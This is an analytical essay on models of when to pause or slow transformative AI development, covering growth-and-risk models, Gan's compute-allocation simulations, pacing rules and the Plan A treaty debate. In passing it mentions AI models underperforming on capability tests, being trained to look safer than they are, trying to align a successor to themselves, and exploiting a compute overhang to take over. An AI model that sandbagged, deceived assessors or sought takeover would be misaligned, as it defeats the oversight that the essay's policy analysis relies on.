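Waiting increases this product as long as p's yearly percentage growth exceeds λ. If another year of research would raise the chance of alignment from 50% to 52%, a relative gain of 4%, humanity should wait unless the background risk for that year is above 4%.

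Suppose that deploying transformative AI today would have a 50% chance of causing extinction, that research cuts this risk by 10% a year, and that the background risk is 0.1% a year. The best time to deploy is when the deployment risk has fallen to about 1%, after nearly 40 years. Waiting that long raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to about 95%. If the background risk were 1% a year, the best time would be after about 17 years, with a deployment risk of about 9%.

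In this model, faster safety research makes a long delay less necessary, but each year of delay also reduces the risk more while the risk is still high. If γ is the rate at which research lowers the deployment risk, the highest risk worth accepting is λ/(λ + γ). In the example with a 0.1% background risk, doubling γ shortens the best wait from nearly 40 years to a little over 20 and halves the highest risk worth accepting, to about 0.5%.

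With a constant background risk, extinction is certain if humanity waits forever, so in the model it is always better to deploy eventually, however dangerous the system is. This result depends on the assumption that an aligned superintelligence would end every other danger. If nuclear weapons remained a threat after deployment, there would be less reason to hurry.

A government that fears for its own survival may deploy AI much earlier than is best for humanity, because it counts its own defeat as part of the background risk. The model's author therefore warned that publishing a safety method could increase the risk of extinction, by making deployment safe enough to tempt such a government but not safe enough for everyone else. But if research lowers the risk steadily, the government would soon have deployed even without the method, at the highest risk it was willing to accept. The method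 does harm only if something else would have held the government back until the risk fell below that level.

### The case for speed

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes the best-known argument that faster progress is safer. In its simplest model, the hazard depends only on the world's level of technology. The cumulative hazard is the sum over all levels of the hazard at each level multiplied by the time the world spends there, so moving through every level twice as fast halves it.

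This reasoning holds even if the next levels are more dangerous than the present one. Faster progress brings those dangers closer, so the annual risk rises for a while and people living through it may think speeding up was a mistake. But they also leave the dangerous levels sooner. If the hazard eventually falls fast enough that its total over time is finite, speed increases the chance of long-term survival. Otherwise a catastrophe is eventually certain, and a temporary burst of speed cannot make it more likely.

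Stopping forever is the worst choice in this model, because even a small hazard accumulates over time. With a hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a thousand years is about 37%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a disaster that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The annual hazard may have been lower then, but humanity would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again.

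They expect the hazard to fall because richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. In a second model, A is the most that people could consume with the technology they have, and x is the fraction they actually consume after paying for safety and giving up dangerous products. The hazard is proportional to A^α × x^β, where β is larger than α. If α is 1 and β is 2, a society whose technology becomes four times as productive can keep the hazard constant by halving x, and still consume twice as much as before. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and their lives more, so they eventually choose to lower the hazard. The hazard therefore rises and then falls, as pollution has done in some industrial countries, and faster growth makes the safer period come sooner.

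A reader of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Aschenbrenner's post about an early draft, objected that the hazard should fall towards zero if growth stops, because nobody would be inventing dangerous technology. One reply was that most of the present hazard probably comes from existing nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate, which would remain. The disagreement is about how much of the hazard is state risk and how much is step risk.

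Even if a pause prolongs exposure to other dangers, that is a weak argument against a short one. At 1% a century, the discussion's example of the present hazard, two extra years would add about 0.02 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. At 0.1% a year, they would add 0.2 points. A two-year pause that lowered the risk from AI by even half a percentage point would be worth the added exposure in either case. In the models, a pause is less favourable when existing AI systems account for much of the hazard.

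Trammell and Aschenbrenner also point out that their first result applies only when every technology that affects the hazard speeds up equally. In their example, the hazard is A multiplied by x, and x falls over time as 1/(1 + t)² because of safety measures that do not depend on A. Faster growth in A, the dangerous technology, does harm here because the safety measures do not speed up with it. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard over all future time is 2, and the chance of survival is about 14%. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

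AI could be such a case. If safety research advances mainly with calendar time, as Soares thought conceptual work does, then speeding up capabilities leaves less protection at each level of capability. But if AI systems do most of the safety research, protection may grow along with capability, and the argument for speed is stronger.

Another problem with slowing only AI is that other dangerous technologies keep advancing. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives this as an argument for acceleration. If superintelligence comes early, humanity may face only the danger from AI, but if it comes late, humanity may first have to survive several other dangers, such as synthetic biology that lets anyone cause an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's reason for wanting superintelligence early is similar, and both arguments work only if superintelligence would protect people from the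 other technologies. Slowing synthetic biology and AI together would avoid the problem, but two campaigns would have to succeed instead of one.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner found no general advantage in speed for step hazard, where each experiment carries a fixed risk whenever it takes place. Doing the experiments sooner changes only the date of a possible catastrophe. In a newer version of the paper (2025), they conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is usually positive and may easily be high.

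They make an exception for experiments that become more dangerous when many happen at once. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, they write that faster growth increases the danger of transitions if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The safest growth rate may then be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state hazard. 2PM, a business publication, took the paper to mean that pausing only increases exposure. That doesn't follow, because the safest speed can be above zero and still far below that of the leading AI companies, and a pause of a year or two is not permanent stagnation.

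### What one more month is worth

In the first model of Trammell and Aschenbrenner, waiting has no benefits, because time alone never makes a technology safer. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) describes how waiting could help. Scaling a technology up slowly gives people time to learn whether it is harmful and to reduce the harm. The paper mostly analyzes learning, but it also shows how to include harm reduction. A harmful technology may become safe at some rate, which stays the same or falls as the technology scales up, because large-scale harms are harder to repair. On that assumption, a month spent on repairs early in the scale-up achieves at least as much as a month spent later.

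Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, put safety research into a model of one AI company. He considered the takeoff period, the stretch between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that dominates top human experts. The company divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. The hazard at any moment is

[h + k × pace] × e^(−S).

Here h is the monthly state hazard of the company's strongest system, and k is the step hazard of each unit of progress in capability. Multiplying k by the pace of progress gives the monthly step hazard. A company that advances twice as fast has twice the step hazard each month, but needs half as many months to make the same progress. S is the company's stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves both kinds of hazard, and knowledge gained on one system also lowers the hazard from later ones.

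Gan's numbers come from judgements. He took three of them from the AI Futures Project: a takeoff period of 18 months at full speed, a 75% probability of catastrophe during it, and a 40% probability under a regime of risk limits, which he represented as a 12-month pause at the start. He also assumed that half of the hazard at full speed is state hazard, and that three quarters of it comes in the upper half of the capability range, which the company crosses in the last three months. Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces hazard, so he chose a rate that would make a 12-month pause reduce 75% to 40%. At that rate, safety research using 5% of compute removes 8.3% of all later hazard each month, which means that S in the formula rises by 0.0861 a month.

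The value of pausing for one more month is then

v = mA − w,

where m is the knowledge gained in a month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of standing still with the present system. Pausing lowers the risk when mA is larger than w. The 2021 deployment model has the same kind of condition, with the growth of p as the gain and the background risk as the cost, and Bostrom uses a version of it in a 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence.

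At the start of the takeoff period, A is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75% probability of catastrophe, and w is only 0.0024. A one-month pause is worth 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024, or about 0.117, and would lower that probability to about 72%. Later months are worth less, as these values from Gan's formulas show.

| Month of the takeoff period | Hazard still ahead (A) | Benefit of a month's research (mA) | Hazard of standing still (w) | Value of a month (v) |
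|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value of pausing becomes negative at month 15.9. Before then, it falls mostly because the company's own system becomes dangerous, so a company that pauses late in the takeoff period does so with a system that might cause the catastrophe it wants to prevent. Between the start and month 15, the hazard still ahead falls by only about a quarter, while the hazard during a pause rises more than twentyfold.

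In Gan's scenario, the benefit of a pause also depends on how the company uses its compute during it. If the company moves compute from capability research to safety research, it learns 2.16 times as fast, the first month is worth 0.255, and pausing helps until month 16.7. If it gives all its compute to customers, it learns at half the usual speed by watching its systems in use, and pausing stops helping at month 14.8.

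These dates depend on guesses, but an early pause would still help even if those guesses were far off. The first month would still lower the risk if safety research were 40 times less productive than Gan assumed, or if the initial system were 40 times as dangerous. The 75% figure matters even less to the decision. Gan mentions lower estimates, including 25% from the forecasting group Samotsvety for an AI takeover by 2100 and medians of 5 to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. Lowering the probability reduces A and w in the same proportion, so it changes how much a month's pause affects the risk, but not whether the pause raises or lowers it. If the probability at full speed were 5%, the first month would lower it by about 0.4 percentage points instead of three.

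The result for late pauses is less secure. Gan's main scenario counts no danger after the takeoff period because it assumes that a highly capable AI still under control could help align its successors. If danger continues, what is learned during a late pause can reduce that later hazard too. A one-month pause at month 17 would break even if the cumulative hazard after the period were about 1.5, equivalent to a 77% chance of catastrophe. That is a high risk, but someone who doubts that the first superhuman systems will solve alignment might expect it.

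### Early and late pauses

Larsen and colleagues thought a year of research near the end would be worth several times as much as an early one. Gan's first results suggest the opposite because he assumed that research is equally productive throughout and that early knowledge keeps its full value. He then let research become more productive as systems improve and let early knowledge lose value, since methods that work on a weak system may fail on a strong one.

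He compared 12-month pauses that start on different dates. During each pause, the company moves its capability-research compute to safety research. Afterwards, it follows the path it would have taken without the pause, at the original pace. The table shows how much each pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75%.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still helps at the end | Best month to start | Fall if the pause starts at once | Fall if it starts in the best month |
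|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Tripled productivity alone gives no reason to delay the pause, because capability rises slowly for most of the takeoff period. By month 9, research is only about 20% more productive than at the start. Fading knowledge alone moves the best date for a pause by two months and barely changes the risk. When both happen, they reinforce each other, and a pause at month 9.2 leaves the company with about 39% more usable knowledge at every later stage than a pause at the start. Waiting until then adds little risk, since only about 6% of the full-speed hazard in Gan's main scenario comes in the first nine months.

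Waiting until the best month, 9.2, still lowers the risk by only about three percentage points more than pausing at once, while either pause lowers it by more than 44. Pausing at once is safer if there is more than about a 6% chance that the later pause never happens, and Soares doubted that developers would stop when the time came. Planners would also have to recognise the right month while capability is accelerating. Stopping a few months early loses little of the benefit, but a pause that starts seven or eight months late may do nothing or increase the risk.

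A slower takeoff strengthens the case for waiting to pause. Gan repeated the comparison with a 36-month takeoff. With tripled productivity and half of early knowledge lost, the best pause started at month 26.1 and lowered the risk by 50.0 points, compared with 43.8 points for an immediate pause. He did not test the five- to tenfold productivity gain that Larsen and colleagues considered plausible.

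The pause with the lowest total risk may also come too late to keep each month's risk within a limit, a condition Gan tests separately.

### When safety research achieves nothing

At the opposite extreme, where safety research produces no knowledge, slowing down only changes how long the world spends with each system. Gan kept the 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed and compared two ways to slow the company.

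One was a constant cap that reduced capability research from 50% of compute to 7.7%. The cap lengthened takeoff from 18 months to 30 and raised the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. The cumulative step hazard stayed at 0.69, but the state hazard rose from 0.69 to about 0.93 because the company spent longer at every level of capability. Trammell and Aschenbrenner favoured speed for the same reason.

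The other was a 12-month pause at the start, after which the company returned to its usual 50%. The pause lowered the probability by 4.7 points, even though nobody learned anything. Gan assumed that compute doubles every six months whether or not the company uses it for research, so after a year's pause the company has four times as much as when it stopped. In his model, four times the compute makes research twice as fast. The company therefore advances at first twice as fast as it would have at the same capability without the pause, and it is still about 35% faster at the end.

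The pause adds only 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, because the company has a fairly safe system during that time. The faster climb afterwards subtracts 0.201, because the company spends less time with dangerous systems. The company reaches the final level about five months late instead of twelve. But a pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, and one that starts at month 15 raises it by 7.7 points.

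The cap did badly in this test because safety research was useless. If safety research is one hundredth as productive as in his main scenario, a cap that also reserves a quarter of compute for it still raises the risk, by 4.6 points. If it is a quarter as productive, the same rule lowers the risk by about 15 points. So someone who opposes slowing down because it prolongs exposure has to believe that safety research achieves very little, or that the company will do little of it. Speeding up safety research and delaying AI are linked here, because the value of a gradual slowdown depends on the research that people do during it.

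### Overhang

Better algorithms can create an overhang, as unused chips can, if researchers keep improving them during a pause but nobody may use them to train a stronger system. People who worry about pauses usually count overhang as a danger. The AI Futures Project warns that compute left idle under an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends. A stock of unused chips and better algorithms could also make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over, because the AI could gather what it needs sooner.

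Yet in Gan's test with useless research, the early pause is beneficial because of the overhang. This result depends on his assumption that step hazard is proportional to speed, which means that a faster climb reduces state hazard without changing the total step hazard.

If step hazard rises more than proportionally with speed, a pause can raise the risk of catastrophe. Suppose, in a variation that Gan did not test, that the monthly step hazard grows with the square of the pace but matches his figures on the company's full-speed path. The faster climb after a 12-month pause would then raise the cumulative step hazard by about 41%, or 0.29. This is more than the 0.173 reduction in state hazard from the pause, so the probability of catastrophe would rise by nearly three percentage points instead of falling by almost five.

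There are good reasons to expect a more than proportional increase. A company that trains systems in quick succession has less time to test each one before using it to build the next, and outsiders have less time to notice warning signs and respond. But if most of the danger comes from running systems already capable of escape, passing through that stage quickly could be safer. Nobody has measured how step hazard changes with speed.

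A regulator can avoid the jump by continuing to limit the pace after the pause. In Gan's scenario, a company that resumes after a year can follow its original path with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%, and use the rest for safety research or customers. The pauses in the timing table above work this way, so their benefits come from safety research and not from a faster climb. If the research were useless, a pause followed by such a limit would only prolong exposure, though a pause at the start would raise the risk by less than one percentage point.

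The size of the overhang also depends on what chip buyers do during the pause. Gan assumed that compute keeps growing at the same rate whatever the rules are. If investors expect a long pause, they may buy fewer chips, and the company will resume with less than four times its former compute. If they expect a short one, they may keep building data centres to be ready when it ends. A pause with a known end date could therefore produce a larger jump than one that ends only when developers have met a safety standard.

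## Pacing rules for AI companies and what they can guarantee

Gan's imaginary company slows down or pauses whenever the model requires it, but a real company needs a rule that it can follow and outsiders can check. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed four such rules in August 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on pacing. The AI Futures Project spent about a week on the proposals and calls them tentative. It would begin with the rule easiest to enforce and work towards better but more difficult ones. It is confident that strict pacing should start once AI fully automates software engineering, which is the beginning of the takeoff period.

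### Four rules for American companies

The easiest rule is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including those used only internally. The government could require companies to use all their compute to run existing models for outside customers (inference). Auditors would have to confirm that no chips were training or improving models. A company could still get ahead by generating training data before the pause, and its engineers could keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. The pause delays the next model by as long as it lasts, though the company may make up some of that time afterwards if its compute has kept growing.

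A less drastic rule sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves 5% for capability research. Auditors would need extensive access inside the company to check that the customer work is real. Otherwise the company could have another firm generate training data with its models and send the data back, or train on its own records of customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would forbid both.

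The share of compute reserved for safety research is harder to check because much research improves both safety and capabilities. The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the research they do with this compute. Auditors would check whether a company had published the results and nearly all the code, so they would not have to judge what counts as safety research. A company that used the compute for capability research would pay for all of it but share the benefits with its competitors. But a company that has to publish almost everything may keep its newest methods out of the experiments, which makes the research less relevant to its strongest systems. The group would therefore start with a share of about 5% and raise it once the details worked.

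The government would also measure capabilities and tighten the shares if progress stayed too fast. This would give companies a reason to make their models underperform on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on the tested tasks and having AI auditors review the companies' research.

The group simulated the 70% and 25% shares from the start of the takeoff period. It assumed that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute directly on them. It concluded that a fixed share adds most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak. By a rough estimate from Gan's model, a company that cuts capability research from 50% of compute to 10% takes about 28 months to cross the takeoff period instead of 18, and one that cuts it to 5% takes about 33.

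Another way to slow research is to limit which AI models companies may use for it. In the group's example, only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could carry out or assist AI research. Auditors would have to examine what a model was doing and judge whether it was AI research. Companies could disguise capability research as testing or safety work if the rule exempted those, so the group would drop the exemptions if they proved too easy to abuse.

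In the simulation, this lag allows faster progress than the compute shares do at low levels of capability and slower progress at high levels. The lag has the largest effect if AI greatly speeds up research, so people who doubt that AI will do this have less reason to object to the lag. In Gan's model, the lag must reach 21 months to delay any milestone by a year, so a nine-month lag would delay each one by less than a year.

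The AI Futures Project considers a cap on risk the best rule if the government can carry it out well. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work causes an existential catastrophe in a coming period. The government would require the weighted average of their estimates to stay below a limit, for example 1% a month. Unlike the other rules, this one would reward a company for withdrawing a model it caught trying to align its successor to itself, because doing so could lower the company's assessed risk.

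But assessors have to judge danger, which is much harder than counting chips. Companies would press assessors to approve their systems, and a company could train its models to look safer than they are. A government could also use a subjective judgement to punish a company it disliked. No one can say in advance how long the delay would be, because that depends on how quickly companies can make their systems safe.

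### The 75% and 40% judgements

The 18-month takeoff and the 75% and 40% risks in Gan's scenario come from an example that the AI Futures Project used to explain the risk cap. In the example, assessors estimate a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover at full speed and think a cap could reduce it to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. Spread over three companies, the 40% comes to roughly 1% per company per month. For comparison, the US aviation regulator allows at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

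The group gave these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how fast takeoff will be and how hard alignment is. The 1% figure also fits only a takeoff of about 18 months. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month, their combined risk is about 42% after 18 months and 60% after 30. A monthly cap therefore gives little protection if it makes the dangerous period too long.

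### Plan A and its critics

American rules alone can delay transformative AI by about a year, based on the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up if US companies stopped. An agreement with China could allow a much longer delay, such as the ten years in the group's *AI 2040* scenario, which it calls Plan A.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, summarised Plan A on Astral Codex Ten. The two governments first locate about 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. In the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a capability limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, they stop at AIs about as able as the best human experts. Guards, constant monitoring and slow network connections keep these AIs inside the data centres while billions of copies work on alignment. Alexander expects them to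 do tens of billions of researcher-years of work. Plan A uses delay mainly to make room for far more safety research, at a capability level where he thinks people can still contain the AI.

He also explains why the plan doesn't wait longer. Treaties collapse, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. A country that hid the remaining 1.5% of chips might build a decisive military AI in somewhat more than a decade. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so ordinary university hardware may eventually be enough to train a dangerous system. Other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, continue in the meantime.

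Some critics doubt that the United States and China would ever sign a deal. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China by offering access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. A deal that preserved a large American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Better inspection would not solve this, because it only helps detect cheating and the dispute would be over who gains from the deal.

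*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan covers in detail how each government would see the other's compute, but has no procedure for deciding what to do next. The AI Futures Project replied that it would welcome a better structure, and that even a loose arrangement with open research would be a significant improvement on the present. That is a reasonable defence of having some deal, but the scenario's ten-year delay depends on two rivals repeatedly agreeing how far to raise the limit.

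Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that if the deal fails, the compute built up under it would make a later race much faster and more dangerous. It adds that algorithms would pile up too, since companies would publish methods that the agreement forbids them to use, and a country that broke the deal could adopt them almost at once. How much the extra compute matters depends on the risk without a deal. If extinction is already 99% likely, a faster race can't make things much worse. If the risk is 10% because a shortage of compute would have prevented a sudden takeoff, the stockpile could raise it dramatically. Plan A's answer is mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side can destroy the other's newest computers if the deal collapses.

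In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a reader doubted that anyone could hold off superintelligence until 2040. The reply was that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading companies had before the deal, an estimate from the group's own modelling, and would struggle to use the best legal AIs for its research without being noticed.

Critics also disagree about whether Plan A is too strict or too lenient. Some readers called its chip tracking a "global panopticon", but Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* disputes this. Séb Krier thought the plan fixed too much in advance and left little room for trial and error, though the AI Futures Project says in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that he misrepresented the plan. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement instead wanted governments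 to stop researchers from sharing discoveries at all. One of the plan's defenders answered that this would slow AI but also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The AI Futures Project includes a stricter alternative, Plan S, and concedes that it might be better than Plan A.

### Promising a risk cap and a deadline together

A government that paces AI without China's agreement has to promise the public that monthly risk will stay below a cap. It also has to promise that no capability milestone will arrive so late that a rival takes the lead. Whether it can keep both promises depends on safety productivity, which is how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard of later systems. Since nobody knows this number, Gan asked how low it could be before the promises became incompatible.

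He allowed a delay of 12 months and set the cap at 0.0492 a month for the three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Without any safety knowledge, just running the final system of the takeoff period would have a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the cap. Safety research has to halve this hazard 5.8 times to bring it down to the cap.

Research can only do this so fast. In Gan's scenario, half of a company's usual learning comes from watching its systems in use, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of safety research's share of compute, so raising that share from 5% to 100% makes learning only 2.74 times as fast. Each halving then takes 2.9 months, and 5.8 halvings take at least 17.2 months.

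The takeoff period can last up to 30 months, with 18 at full speed and 12 of delay. If research is less productive than in the scenario, the 17.2 months grow in proportion. They exceed 30 once productivity falls below 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value. Below that level, no rule can guarantee both the cap and the limit on delay. The government would have to loosen the cap, accept a longer delay or find a better way of doing safety research.

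Gan's formulas imply that, at the fitted productivity, neither a year of delay nor more safety research would be enough alone. If safety research kept its usual 5% of compute, the 5.8 halvings would take 47 months, so the delay would have to be 29 months instead of 12. If there were no delay, only 18 months would be available, and capability research would need its usual half of the compute throughout. Even if safety research got the other half, the halvings would take almost 23 months.

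### Learn, then replay

The figure of 0.57 is optimistic because it assumes that all compute goes to safety research for 30 months, leaving none for developing the final system. Gan therefore looked for a plan that a company could carry out and found one that works if productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value.

For the first 12 months, the company puts all its compute into safety research and does not advance capability. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, a year late. Because compute has grown in the meantime, development takes only 12.5% of the company's compute, and the rest goes to safety research. Gan compares this to climbers who get used to the altitude at base camp and then follow the normal schedule to the summit.

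If productivity is 0.69, the hazard just reaches the cap as the company completes the final system, and the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. If productivity equals the fitted value, the probability of catastrophe is 2%.

This leaves customers with nothing until month 30, so they lose all of the first two years' services. Over five years they lose only 13%, because most of the value comes near the end, when the company has far more compute and better models. Gan measures services by the square root of customers' compute multiplied by model quality, so each extra chip is worth less than the one before. Business customers who depend on AI every day might consider a 30-month shutdown much worse than this formula implies.

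Better evidence about safety productivity would reduce the services customers lose. If the government could rule out productivity below the fitted value, the version of the plan with the smallest loss of services would need only 7.5 months of learning at the start. Afterwards customers would get 38.9% of compute, and over five years they would lose 4.1% of services. The risk would again be 8%, because this version has no safety margin if productivity is exactly at the fitted value.

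The plan depends on early knowledge staying useful. If half of that knowledge is lost by the end of the takeoff period, the company needs productivity of 1.07 times the fitted value instead of 0.69 times. If the takeoff lasts 36 months, the promises are slightly easier to keep, since learn-then-replay needs only 0.59 times the fitted value, but customers wait 48 months and lose 43% of five-year services.

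A cap can also rule out the pause that would reduce total risk most. When research became more productive and early knowledge faded, the best option was a 12-month pause starting at month 9.2. A looser cap of 0.15 a month rules out that pause and allows only those that start between months 13.5 and 15.8. Earlier pauses produce too little lasting knowledge to protect the final systems, and later ones begin after the company has broken the cap. The best permitted pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 43 percentage points, compared with 48 for the pause at month 9.2. With a cap of 0.0492, no starting date keeps the company within the limit, because it returns to its usual 5% for safety research after the pause.

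### Fixed dates or fixed risk

Minimum compute shares determine how fast capability advances, regardless of what safety research achieves, so a government knows the delay in advance but not the risk. A risk cap instead limits the monthly risk and leaves the length of the delay uncertain.

Gan compared the compute shares with the cap by setting each to cause a 12-month delay at the fitted productivity. The compute shares give 7.7% to capability research and 25% to safety research. Under the cap, the company slows down only when it reaches the limit, and moves the compute this frees into safety research. Gan then lowered productivity while keeping the full-speed risk at 75%.

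| Safety productivity | Delay under compute shares | Change in risk under compute shares | Delay under the cap | Change in risk under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted value | 12 months | −58.6 points | 12 months | −10.5 points |
| Half | 12 months | −34.7 points | 25 months | +6.6 points |
| A quarter | 12 months | −15.3 points | 52 months | +20.1 points |

The cap can increase total risk because the company spends years just below the limit with dangerous systems. This result depends partly on how Gan varied productivity, since he kept the full-speed risk at 75%. When he instead kept the danger of each system the same, halving productivity raised the full-speed risk to 93.5%, and the cap lowered it to 88.1%. But the delay was almost 33 months, so the company still missed the deadline by a wide margin.

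Even at the fitted productivity, this cap reduces the risk only from 75% to 64.5%, far less than the reduction to 40% in the AI Futures Project's example. Learn-then-replay stays within the same cap and leaves a risk of 2%, because the company does more safety research at the start instead of waiting until it reaches the limit. The AI Futures Project warns that a cap on near-term risk may not give companies enough reason to do long-run alignment research. A government could address this by combining the cap with a minimum share of compute for safety research from the start.

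The group nevertheless prefers to slow down late, when AI can help with alignment and going too fast is most dangerous. Gan's results support this only under some conditions. He repeated the comparison for ten versions of the safety technology, adjusting every rule to use exactly a year of delay. The compute shares lowered the risk in all ten, by 15 to 71 points. The cap's effect on risk ranged from a 74-point fall to a 24-point rise. The cap did slightly better than the shares when safety research became three times as productive by the end, or when the output of that research grew with the company's total compute. It did worst when safety research was weak or when a fifth of safety compute also advanced capabilities. Anyone unsure which version is right has good reason to choose the compute shares, especially since auditors can check them more easily.

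### Who gives up compute for safety research

Extra compute for safety research has to come from customers or from capability research. Either source speeds up safety research, but only taking compute from capability research also delays transformative AI. Under the AI Futures Project's minimum shares, all of the extra compute comes from capability research. In Gan's scenario, customers start with 45% of compute, so guaranteeing them 70% would increase their share.

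In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) also tested a rule that takes compute only from customers. It lowered the risk by 29 points without any delay, about half the reduction that the compute shares achieved with a year's delay. Because the rules reduce services by different amounts, Gan then asked which source of compute removes more risk for the same loss of services.

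Taking a percentage point of compute from capability research removes 25% more hazard than taking it from customers, because safety knowledge has more time to build up before each new system arrives. Each point delays the end of the takeoff period by only about three days. The advantage disappears if safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumed, since the company then spends longer with each dangerous system while learning little.

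Delay also means that customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research no longer needs once the takeoff period ends. If customers could use all of that compute, their share would jump from 45% to 95%, and they would lose a lot by waiting. If they could use none of it, they would lose much less. Gan's break-even point is a customer share of 63.5% after takeoff. Above that share, taking compute from customers does less harm than taking it from capability research, while below it capability research should contribute too.

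He then worked out the best use of a fixed budget of lost services, measured against what customers would have received during the takeoff period. The risk at full speed is again 75%.

| Services customers give up | Risk if only customers contribute | Risk if both contribute and customers can use all freed compute | Risk if both contribute and customers can use none of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0%, no real delay | 50.1%, half a month's delay |
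| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9%, 1 month's delay | 28.2%, 2.3 months' delay |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1%, 2.8 months' delay | 14.5%, 5.1 months' delay |

With a small budget, delay adds almost nothing to what faster safety research achieves. The company does best by putting more than a third of its compute into safety research at the start, when customers lose least, and returning to the usual 5% halfway through the capability range. With a larger budget, customers have little compute left and each further loss hurts them more, so slowing capability research becomes the better option. Even then the delays are short, because slowing research at the start gives knowledge more time to build up before every later system.

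The same source is still cheaper if the risk at full speed is 25%. In that case, customers' contributions alone lower the risk to about 14% with the smallest budget.

In Gan's calculations, once capability research takes more than 64% of compute, it should give up whatever compute customers can use. He cites estimates on both sides of that figure. Research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, and about 60% of Anthropic's in 2025. Anthropic's filing for its share offering implies that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That includes free users, internal use and some safety research, so capability research's share could still be below 64%. Studies of short-run demand suggest that the value customers place on extra AI services falls faster than he assumed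 as they get more. Taking a large amount of compute away from customers would then do them more harm, which favours delay, though demand may respond differently over longer periods.

### What the guarantees take for granted

Gan assumes that the company follows the rule and that the government can observe everything the rule depends on. These assumptions come closest to holding for the pause and the customer share, because chips are large, expensive and fairly easy to count. They are much less realistic for the risk cap. For example, the AI Futures Project notes that METR's outside risk report on AI companies gives no numerical estimate of the risk. A promise to keep the hazard below 1.6% a month means little if competent assessors could reasonably estimate it at 0.5% or 5%.

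Gan's assumption that compute keeps doubling every six months is hardest to believe for learn-then-replay. Compute would grow 32-fold over those 30 months while the company earned nothing from customers. A government might pay for that, or investors might if they expected enormous profits later, but a company with no revenue would more likely stop buying chips. It would then need more than 12.5% of its compute to repeat the development path, leaving less for safety research. Under a rule that limits the share of compute used for capability research, compute could instead grow faster than Gan assumed, because a company might buy more chips to restore its speed. Gan mentions this possibility but does not model it.

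The model represents a rival only as a deadline, so the rival can't react to what the leader does. In practice, a 12-month delay is safe only if the rival would take at least that long to catch up and doesn't speed up when the leader slows down.

The thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 are fractions of a productivity that Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's example. If a year's pause would achieve less than he assumed from that example, the true productivity could easily be below both thresholds. If the AI Futures Project overestimated the danger, the promises would be easier to keep. Suppose the risk at full speed is 25%, research is as productive as Gan assumed, and the government keeps the cap at 0.0492. The final system's hazard then has to fall by a factor of 12 instead of 57, which takes about 10.5 months of all-out research. The required productivity drops from 0.57 to 0.35 of the fitted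 value. Gan keeps 0.57 for lower risks because he tightens the cap in proportion, but a government would not have to do that.

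## Models of what delay costs the people who wait

Customers lost some AI services under the pacing rules that Gan tested. A long delay could also lead to more deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Many of them would live much longer if superintelligence came in time and could cure diseases and reverse ageing. A delay could therefore shorten the lives of people alive today even if it lowered the risk of extinction.

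### Bostrom's model of when to launch

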